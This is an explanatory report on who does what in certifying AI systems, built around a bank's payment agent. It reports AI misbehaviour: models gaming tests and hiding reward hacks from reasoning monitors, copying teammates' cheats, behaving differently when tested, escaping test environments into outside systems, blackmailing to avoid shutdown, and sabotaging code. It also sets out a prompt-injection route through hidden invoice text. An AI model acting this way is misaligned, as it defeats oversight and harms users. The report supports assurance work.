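# Who Does What in Certifying AI: Industry Experts, Safety Researchers, Evaluation Specialists, Regulators and Enterprise Users

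## What does certifying an AI system involve, and who takes part?

Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a system, product or organisation meets stated requirements. It lets buyers who cannot inspect something themselves rely on someone who has. In aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices, regulators' rules create a need for it, and in other fields companies seek certificates to stand out from competitors. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, asked experts from several such fields how certification had developed. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently one of the last parts of governance to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment. In AI, people are selling certificates while the standards and tests are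 still being developed.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) sorts assessments by who carries them out. A first party is the provider of the thing being assessed, or anyone acting under the provider's control, so an internal audit is a first-party assessment even when an outside consultant does it. A second party has a user's interest in the thing. This group includes buyers and regulators who enforce consumer-protection rules. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. In draft guidelines for certification schemes, ISO (2025) reserves the word "certification" for statements by third parties. Under that definition, a vendor's own declaration that its software is safe is not certification, and neither is a bank's approval of its supplier,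 however thorough.

An evaluation technically tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. An audit examines evidence, records and controls against stated criteria. Either can supply evidence for a certificate without being one. Usage varies, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses "evaluation" for the study of organisations as well as systems. Under ISO's draft, a test result applies only to the items tested, while a certificate can cover the whole object they came from. For example, a tester who sends an AI system a batch of fraudulent requests can report how it handled that batch, but whoever signs a certificate for the system is also vouching for how it handles requests that weren't tested.

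An assessor is any person or firm that examines a system or organisation for a certificate. Accreditation is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. For example, the testing company DEKRA (2025) announced that the American accreditation body ANAB had accredited it to certify client organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

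A certification scheme is the full set of rules for a certificate, covering its scope, requirements, tests, assessors, validity and withdrawal. The body that writes and maintains these rules is called the scheme owner. It can be a government authority, a trade association or the assessing firm itself.

### An example: the bank's payment agent

Suppose a bank wants to offer its customers an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own by operating other software. The bank buys the agent from a vendor, which builds it on a large language model rented from a frontier developer, a company whose general-purpose models are at or near the state of the art. Customers write to the agent in plain language, and it can pay their bills, transfer their savings and send money to people they have never paid before. If the agent makes a mistake or someone tricks it, a customer can lose money, and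 the bank cannot always get the payment back. The bank's directors want the agent certified before they switch it on.

### The decisions behind a certificate

Someone first has to decide what will be certified. *RAI Certification*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists systems, components, development processes, developers, operators and whole organisations as candidates. Even a single agent has no obvious boundary. The bank's agent consists of a model, the instructions around it, the payment tools it may call and the data it reads, and an assessment that excluded transfers to new payees would miss its riskiest function. The party that sets the scope can be one that benefits from keeping it narrow. Under AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit, as the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points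 out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, firms with several agents typically start with the riskiest.

The next decision is how much harm to tolerate. A risk threshold sets the limit by the probability and severity of harm, such as how often the agent may pay the wrong person and how much money it may misdirect. A capability threshold sets it by what a model can do, and usually specifies the safeguards that then become compulsory. ISO's draft permits requirements as loose as "safe to use", though it recommends specifying outcomes with limiting values and tolerances. Early AI standards often left the question unanswered. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), experts convened by the University of Toronto and two partner organisations complained that draft standards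 either left the meaning of "responsible" AI open or defined it in detail that governments might not agree with. They wanted governments to settle the aims first.

A test lets an assessor observe whether the system stays within the limit. For the bank's agent, it might consist of forged invoices, muddled instructions from honest customers and hidden commands inside a payment request. The assessor would have to try each many times, because the agent can respond differently to the same request. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group lists this uncertainty, changing datasets and opaque models that vendors buy off the shelf among the features of AI that fit badly with established certification. For the near term, it recommends working around these features with process analysis, impact assessments and continued surveillance, which implies that testing alone is not enough to justify a certificate.

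Other assessors can repeat the work only if someone writes it down. A standard is a written set of requirements or methods that a recognised body or consortium has agreed. ISO describes a trade-off in drafting one. General rules leave assessors to fill in the details, so two certificates from the same scheme may rest on quite different amounts of work. Very detailed rules make certificates consistent, but they narrow the scheme's use and can delay improvements. Some certifiers avoid drafting rules by borrowing existing texts. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group found people already basing assessments on guidance documents whose publishers never meant them for that use.

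The next step is choosing the assessor, and a scheme owner that requires accreditation can still leave this choice to the applicant. Zeltser notes that vendors seeking an AIUC-1 certificate choose their auditor from firms that the scheme's owner has accredited, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 uses certification bodies accredited by outside organizations.

Deciding whether to certify an AI system is a separate step from examining it. Under ISO's draft, a reviewer checks that the assessors looked at the right object, applied the right requirements and followed the scheme's methods. Someone then decides whether the evidence is enough. ISO calls this decision the defining activity of the process, but allows the same person to do the review and make the decision.

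Scheme owners also set how long a certificate lasts, which product changes require a new assessment and when to withdraw the certificate. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that sells AI agents, an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, with technical testing at least every three months. That may not be often enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, since a developer may relax a filter, add a tool or send some requests to a different model. If the vendor changes the model in the bank's agent in the second week, for example, the bank's certificate is for a product it no longer runs. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

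A certificate's effect depends on buyers and the law. The bank might refuse to buy without one, or accept one in place of some of its own checks. A certificate gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself, as ISO notes, so any legal force has to come from a contract or a statute. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to act on selecting and regulating independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems. An earlier draft would also have required courts to presume that the developer of a model certified by an approved body had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators dropped this provision. CIO Dive reported that the governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, at the same time, which creates a state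 registry of AI auditors.

### Three things a certificate can cover

Several companies may tell the bank that they are "certified" and mean different things. Some certificates, such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, cover an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures for handling AI. ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025) sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. It describes their clients as organisations that provide, develop or use AI systems, so the frontier developer, the vendor and the bank could each hold one. Other certificates, such as those for AIUC-1, cover a particular product or agent.

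The largest thing that could be certified is a frontier developer's safety practices as a whole. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine such a company's models, including those it uses only internally, along with its computing hardware and governance. They describe an "abstraction error", in which someone examines one part correctly and then draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or audit AI and might gain from such audits, but their argument about partial evidence does not depend on that.

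It is easy to make this error with the vendor's management-system certificate. The certificate is evidence that the vendor has procedures for reviewing risk, but an agent that has been through those procedures can still pay a forged invoice. IAS (2021), an accreditation body, teaches that a company may not put a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or use the mark in any way that suggests the product conforms. The Schwartz Reisman Institute group says people still often confuse management-system certification with product certification, and it wants joint certificates that cover both.

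A certificate for the agent, by contrast, shows the bank how one configuration performed, but very little about how the vendor will manage the next version or respond to an incident. It shows even less about the frontier developer, which may run other models with weaker safeguards, or protect its public service well but leave its training systems poorly secured. If thieves copy the model, they can run it without the safeguards the assessor saw.

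A good report on the frontier developer doesn't establish that the agent is safe either. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm once a vendor connects it to tools and lets it work through a long series of steps. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies. Brundage and colleagues accept that someone would still have to assess particular uses. They also argue that an audit of a company building on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too. For the bank, the agent's certificate would then depend partly on an audit that the vendor may have no power to arrange.

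### The five groups

Industry experts include the developers' engineers and specialists from the field where a system will be used. The engineers behind the bank's agent know which tools it can call and where it failed during development. Payments specialists know how fraudsters operate and which transfers a bank can recover. Each group may know little about the other's subject.

Safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm, including in ways their makers never intended, and how to prevent it. They develop threat models, which describe how a system could lead to a particular harm, and safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the bank's agent, they would ask whether it might obey a command hidden in an invoice or behave better in tests than in real use. Evaluation specialists design, run and interpret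 tests, and some of them audit developers. They can judge whether success with simulated payments predicts how the agent will handle real ones, and how many trials are needed to support a claim.

Regulators are the public authorities that make and enforce binding rules. A banking regulator can compare incidents across many banks and impose a limit on all of them, but it usually knows less about this agent than the vendor does. Enterprise users are organisations that buy and use AI systems. The bank knows its customers, its payment limits and which transfers its staff will check by hand.

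One person or firm may belong to two groups. A bank that builds its own AI agent is both a developer and a user, and a safety researcher may work for a frontier developer. One company can also hold several roles within a certification scheme. According to Zeltser, the company behind AIUC-1 writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible.

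Agarwal and Nene (2025) propose one division of the work in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*. Governments and multilateral organisations are responsible for laws, standards bodies for standards and assessment procedures, researchers and industry for testing tools, and developers and auditors for certification. Their list has no separate layer for acceptable risk and does not make buyers responsible for anything. Both omissions would matter for the bank's agent, and several decisions could plausibly fall to more than one party.

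| Decision | Who might take it for the bank's agent | Whose knowledge they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The vendor, or the bank in its purchase terms | The vendor's engineers and the bank's payments staff |
| Acceptable risk | A banking regulator, or the bank if no rule exists | Fraud specialists and safety researchers |
| Test | Evaluation specialists | Fraud specialists and safety researchers, for attacks worth trying |
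| Written standard | A standards body or the scheme owner | Evaluation specialists, engineers and the bank |
| Choice of assessor | The vendor, the bank or the scheme owner | An accreditation body |
| Verdict | The certification body | The testers and auditors who gathered the evidence |
| Validity and retesting | The scheme owner | The vendor's engineers, who know when the agent changes |
| Use of the result | The bank, a regulator or a court | The assessor, on what the certificate leaves out |

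A rigorous fraud test is of little use to the bank if the vendor excluded large transfers from the scope, or if the model changed a week later. The weakest of these decisions limits how useful the certificate is, and when different parties make them, each may do its own part well without noticing which decision is weakest.

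## What do industry experts contribute?

An assessor who tries out a bank's payment agent sees only what a customer would see. The engineers who built it know why it behaves as it does, and a test designed without their help can easily miss the most likely failures.

### What the engineers know

Much of this knowledge concerns architecture, meaning how the model, its instructions, its tools and its filters fit together. Suppose the agent refuses to send $50,000 to a stranger. An engineer can tell whether the model classified the request as suspicious or a separate program blocked it for exceeding a limit, which a tester can't tell from the refusal. The difference matters because a fraudster might use a better story to get the model to approve the transfer, but a limit in ordinary software would still block it.

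Training history is even harder to see from outside. If the vendor trained the agent on a collection of forged invoices, a high score on similar forgeries is weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind. Only the people who assembled the collection know what was in it. They also know what the training rewarded, which matters because an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may push through a payment it should have queried. For the bank's agent, this knowledge is split between two companies. The vendor's engineers know what training they added, but the frontier developer may have told them little about how it trained the underlying model.

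Engineers also see failures that never reach a customer. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed tests in which models got beyond the test environment. An assessor examining the finished products would probably never have learned of these cases, yet they show that assessors should check how well the test environment is sealed.

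A developer can disclose every incident it knows about and still give an incomplete list, because even insiders may not notice every incident. In mid-2026, OpenAI's agents got into the websites of two US government bodies, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI later confirmed this. Görgen (2026) says in a critical commentary, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, that the company did not notice at the time.

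Finally, engineers can say which safeguards are feasible and what drawbacks each would have. A cautious regulator might want a person to approve every payment the agent makes. The vendor's engineers could point out that requiring approval only for first payments to new payees would cover the riskiest transfers with far fewer interruptions. They would also know whether the software could enforce that rule.

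### What specialists from the field add

An engineer can count an agent's errors, but often only someone from the field knows which ones do harm. Suppose two versions of the bank's agent each handle 10,000 payments. The first makes 50 mistakes, each a duplicate payment of $80 to a utility company, and the bank recovers 95% of the money. The loss is 50 × $80 × 0.05, or $200. The second makes 10 mistakes, but each sends $3,000 to a fraudster's new account, and the bank recovers 20%. That loss is 10 × $3,000 × 0.8, or $24,000. The second version makes a fifth as many errors but loses 120 times as much money. A tester who compared only error counts would recommend the second version, and would need recovery rates from the payments staff to calculate the losses.

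A clinician can judge which errors matter most in a program that summarises patients' notes. Misdating a routine visit and leaving out a penicillin allergy may each count as one error in a test score, though the second is much more likely to kill someone. The clinician also knows whether a pharmacist would catch the omission or whether the summary is the last thing anyone reads before prescribing.

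Standard tests often leave out this kind of detail. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its responses vary. Curi adds that some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to market new models. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it benefits if buyers think existing tests are inadequate, but anyone can check Syphard's claim by looking at what a given test measures.

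Specialists have blind spots too. A fraud investigator is used to human fraudsters and victims, and may not think to test whether an AI would obey a command hidden in white text on an invoice, since no human clerk would. A bank's staff may also count the bank's losses more carefully than its customers'.

### How companies set and judge their own thresholds

Frontier developers already turn some of their knowledge into rules, which they publish as safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Such frameworks rely largely on capability thresholds, and the company itself decides what evidence would show that a model has reached one. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls both companies' efforts serious but points out that they are internal, and that each company sets its own thresholds and decides how transparent to be. If the bank's vendor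 worked this way, it would choose the tolerable fraud rate, run the fraud test, grade the result and decide how much of it the bank could read.

A threshold can also depend on a forecast. For example, a framework's threshold for AI that speeds up AI development might be met if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it.

Including expectations makes the threshold more cautious, since the company can act before a dangerous model exists. It also makes the judgement harder to check. An outside tester can rerun a test on a model, but a forecast depends on research plans and internal measurements that only the developer has. A company that wanted to avoid its own threshold could forecast slower progress. A company that announces it has crossed the threshold is easier to believe, because it is admitting a risk, though investors also like to hear about rapid progress.

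### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump has told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia).

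The accord contains four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force chaired by the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the deadlines from a White House statement, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI, another of Musk's companies.

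| Commitment in the accord | Deadline agreed in December | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) and keep them from hacking | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | How much capability or risk is too much |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | 31 December 2026 | Whether the team can stop a release |
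| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 | When the auditor must finish, and what counts as independent |
| An independent board committee that oversees the work and receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether anyone outside the company sees the reports |

The accord asks the external auditor to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they are intended to operate. If a developer set an alarm to sound only after a model had broken into a hundred outside systems, an auditor could truthfully report that the alarm was operating as intended. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The first commitment names cybersecurity, biosecurity and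 chemical threats only as examples. The "critical areas" that the controls must monitor were still not fully defined after the December meeting, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

The companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, so an auditor could start work with nothing settled to audit against. This might be an advantage if the auditors help make the standards stricter, but the published commitments don't require the companies to listen to them.

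The commitments also remain voluntary. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism, and the phrase "morally binding" was Trump's. Görgen notes that the accord gives no public authority the right to receive reports or impose penalties. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the task force went somewhat further in October and told AI companies to report incidents. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and Zuckerberg used similar words.

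### The case for industry leadership

People who want industry to lead usually cite its expertise first. A White House official told Curi that companies have the most expertise in AI and understand what the government's voluntary framework requires. Duball reports that Trump said it was very hard for anyone to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that employees of frontier developers are well suited to evaluating what models can do.

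Another argument for industry's role is that companies can act faster than lawmakers. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress and a lack of consensus had made an earlier House AI task force's proposals obsolete. A company can change a test or hold back a model without a statute. The White House official said that companies that think the situation is dire have every right and ability to throttle their models.

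The official is probably right about expertise, at least when it comes to the models themselves. But the official also complained that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything", which suggests that expertise alone won't produce a common threshold. At a G7 meeting in 2026, the companies' representatives proposed sharing some oversight responsibilities with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society join the process and someone can enforce the results.

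### The case against

A developer that certifies its own AI as safe is judging a product it wants to sell, and it is usually in a hurry. The Fortune commentary calls restraint by one company alone a "strategic liability" when its rivals carry on. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But commercial pressure does not determine every decision. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could make confident decisions about safety.

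Some OpenAI staff raised concerns about cybersecurity before the company's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball, citing a New York Times report based on company emails, says that executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that account is correct, the company had the expertise it needed months in advance and didn't act on it. An assessor who interviewed the worried staff would have learned something that wasn't in the company's official statements.

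In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) argues that government lacks the agility and expertise to solve the problem alone, but that AI engineers take direction from companies pursuing profit. Sharma proposes licensing engineers who build commercial AI products, as states license doctors, and having them agree on technical and ethical standards for each field of use. A licensed engineer could then cite a professional duty when refusing an employer's request to skip a security check. However, the engineers would police themselves, and many would still depend on the same few employers for work.

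Companies also choose what to disclose. Curi reports that OpenAI identified six new incidents and then published a voluntary playbook for reporting incidents, with third-party auditors for the more complex cases. Henry Papadatos, director of SaferAI, welcomed such disclosures but said they depended only on the companies' goodwill. Voluntary reporting also makes comparisons between companies unreliable, because a developer that looks hard for incidents and publishes six can appear more dangerous than one that never looked.

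About 73% of respondents to a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The poll can't show whether the companies' safeguards work. Still, a certificate is supposed to reassure people who can't inspect the system, and a company's own assurances seem unlikely to do that for most of them.

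### Which inputs need outside checking

How much an assessor can rely on a company's information depends on what the company would gain if it were wrong and how soon someone would notice. The vendor's description of the agent's tools and filters is fairly safe to rely on, since the assessor can compare it with the software. Engineers' suggestions about where the agent might fail are also fairly safe, because a poor suggestion wastes only a few tests. The assessor can place similar trust in payments specialists' ranking of harmful errors, provided someone also represents the customers.

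Developers' admissions of failure are also credible, but only as a minimum. An assessor can accept that Anthropic's models entered outside systems in four cases without accepting that there were no others. Outsiders can usually act on a developer's statement that its model has reached a threshold. But if the developer says that a model is below the threshold, or that a safeguard works, someone independent needs to see the internal records, repeat the tests and try to break the safeguard.

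Claims that a safeguard is impossible need checking, for instance by an engineer from another firm, because a vendor sometimes means only that it can't build the safeguard before the launch. If the vendor's AI system makes payments for a bank, its engineers can estimate how much money would be misdirected at each payment limit, but they have no special knowledge of how much the bank's customers should have to risk.

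## What do safety researchers contribute?

Safety researchers look for failures that haven't happened yet, and for reasons a system might pass its tests and still cause harm. Engineers, by contrast, can tell an assessor how the bank's payment agent failed during development, and payments staff can say which failures cost money. Before anyone designs a test, safety researchers can show a scheme owner what a certificate needs to cover.

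### From a hazard to a property worth certifying

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examined the cyberattack thresholds in leading developers' safety frameworks and found that they were typically not grounded in specific threat models, which describe how harm would come about. Most are capability thresholds, such as the ability to automate attacks on well-defended targets. Meta's framework started from outcomes instead, including widespread economic damage from fraud. For that outcome, it describes a scenario in which AI runs entire scams, from winning a victim's trust to moving the money, and lists the abilities a model would need, including planning over many steps.

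A researcher could treat the bank's agent the same way. The hazard is that a customer's money goes to a fraudster, and one route to it has five steps:

1. A fraudster sends the customer an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to pay a different account.
2. The customer asks the agent to pay the invoice.
3. The agent treats the hidden text as an instruction from the customer.
4. The payment software allows a transfer to an account the customer has never paid.
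5. The bank can't get the money back.

Suppose that one invoice in 10,000 contains such a command, the agent obeys 5% of them, the software lets half of those payments through, and the bank fails to recover 80% of the payments that go through. The chance that an invoice causes a loss is 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8, or two in a million. A bank that handles five million invoices a year would expect ten losses a year. If fraudsters learned of the weakness and sent a hundred times as many of these invoices, the bank would expect 1,000 losses, though the agent would still score 95% on the same test. If the bank then asked customers to approve every first payment to a new account, and they caught 90% of the fraudulent ones, expected losses would fall to 100 without any change to the model.

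The certificate therefore has to state that the whole payment system sends no more than a given number of payments per million to accounts the customer didn't choose, whatever the documents contain. This means it covers the payment software and the approval screen as well as the model. If the screen shows only the payee's name, which the fraudster typed, customers will approve payments they should have stopped. The certificate also has to state how many malicious invoices the assessor assumed, so the bank can tell when the assumption no longer holds.

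Simple multiplication leaves out how the steps affect one another. For example, fraudsters will send more of these invoices if the agent keeps paying them. Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts can update as evidence arrives. The result still depends on the input estimates, which may be little better than guesses for a new kind of fraud.

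### Safety cases

Once a developer has worked out how harm could happen, it can argue in a safety case that the risk is low enough to accept. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases have become prominent in frontier developers' policies. Safety cases help a certification body by breaking a broad claim of safety into smaller claims that someone can check.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The argument assumes that a model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and also understand its own situation to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

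Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case, an argument that its model lacks the abilities needed to scheme. They describe the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised the safety case's clarity but found that it never defined "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition: a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether the safety case covered the model alone or the model with its tools, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The safety case included no argument for how long it would stay valid, even though it relied on the model lacking some abilities that developers actively work to improve.

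The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change that nobody had tried to hide. The CrowdStrike losses meet the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, though Knight Capital's do not. If an AI with similar access could do as much damage, even a well-run test showing that it is bad at stealth is weak evidence of safety. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, so the company may have documents that answer some of their other objections.

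Buyers further down the chain have a different problem, which is that frontier developers don't make safety cases for their models available to customers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. The company could build a safety case for its own product but would benefit from having one for the underlying model. The vendor of the bank's agent would have the same problem.

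Barrett and colleagues warn that AI can now produce documents that seem coherent without anyone understanding the system they describe. A long safety case used to be evidence that somebody had thought hard about the risks. They propose that whoever approves a system should also show that they can explain the argument, predict the effects of a change and challenge weak points. The team has devised tests of these abilities but has not yet tried them on decision-makers.

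### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

Researchers also discover failures that nobody had thought to include in a threat model. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. Examples published the year before included models that blackmailed a user in an experiment to avoid being shut down. A certification scheme that tested only for the 2025 failures could have missed all four new ones.

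Some discoveries cast doubt on the test itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an assessor can read it for signs of reward hacking, or satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that prints the test's expected answer without calculating anything.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the reasoning by the end of the run, but solutions with features typical of hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.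 In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

This could mislead an assessor. If the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 26% more at the end, it would have mentioned 888 at first and about 801 later. An assessor who counted only these mentions would report a 10% improvement, even though the unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459.

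A pass based on reading transcripts could therefore be wrong without the transcripts showing it. Assessors need to check what the system did as well as what it wrote, and to ask the developer whether training ever penalised the reasoning. This was one small run, so the percentages may not hold for other models. Transcripts are still useful, since even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. An assessor can usually treat a described shortcut as a reason to investigate, but learns much less from a transcript that doesn't mention one.

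Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) point out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting reward hacking. They instead build known shortcuts into the tasks, so that software can record when a model takes one.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently in a team. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. The results below come from GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model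 that most of the agents ran on.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| At least one cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
| No cheating neighbour in the same kind of network | 2% |

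Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. The AI reviewer approved just one of the 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. The timing of warnings also mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it already had.

The effect varied between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a scheme owner could not safely exempt Anthropic's models from team tests, because Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

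Suppose the bank uses one agent to read invoices, another to match them to orders and a third to make the payments, and all three share a log. An assessor who tests the third agent with an empty log won't find out what it does after another agent has broken a payment rule and the log shows "completed". So a certificate for one agent may not cover the team. To do that, its scope would have to name the other agents, what they share and what happens to rejected work. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work.

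Small details of the set-up matter even for a single agent. Vaid told some single agents only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents in teams that had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. An assessment's result may no longer apply if the vendor later adds one sentence to the agent's instructions.

These experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they don't show that 94% of payment agents would copy a colleague's fraud. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That is encouraging, but GPT-5.6 Luna also rarely cheated when it worked alone, so a low rate for a single agent doesn't establish how a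 team will behave.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Certifying an AI system means assuming that it will behave in use roughly as it did in the assessment. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, examined one way this assumption can fail by giving models the same tasks but changing who the user appeared to be. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer models.

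A small difference in behaviour can mean a large difference in harm. If a bank's AI agent rejects 99% of forged invoices in a test but 95% in ordinary use, it pays five times as many forgeries as the test predicted. More trials wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how the agent behaves in tests. Google's safety report has a section on whether Gemini 4 Argon recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks, so at least one developer treats this as something to check before relying on a result.

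Researchers disagree about the remedy. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that such random samples don't let anyone anticipate new problems. The bank's records of live payments could reveal differences between the model's behaviour in tests and in use, but possibly only after customers had lost money.

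### Disagreement, novelty and employers

Safety researchers also disagree about which risks matter most. Some study how humanity could lose control of AI, while others study harms such as discrimination by hiring software. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important ways that risks arise or the harms that most affect people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

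A certification scheme with a limited budget has to choose which of these risks to examine. A researcher who specialises in scheming might spend weeks on whether the bank's agent has hidden aims and no time on whether it misreads requests from customers with limited English. Researchers can estimate how likely each failure is, but the bank can't rely on their expertise to decide how much weight to give each kind of harm.

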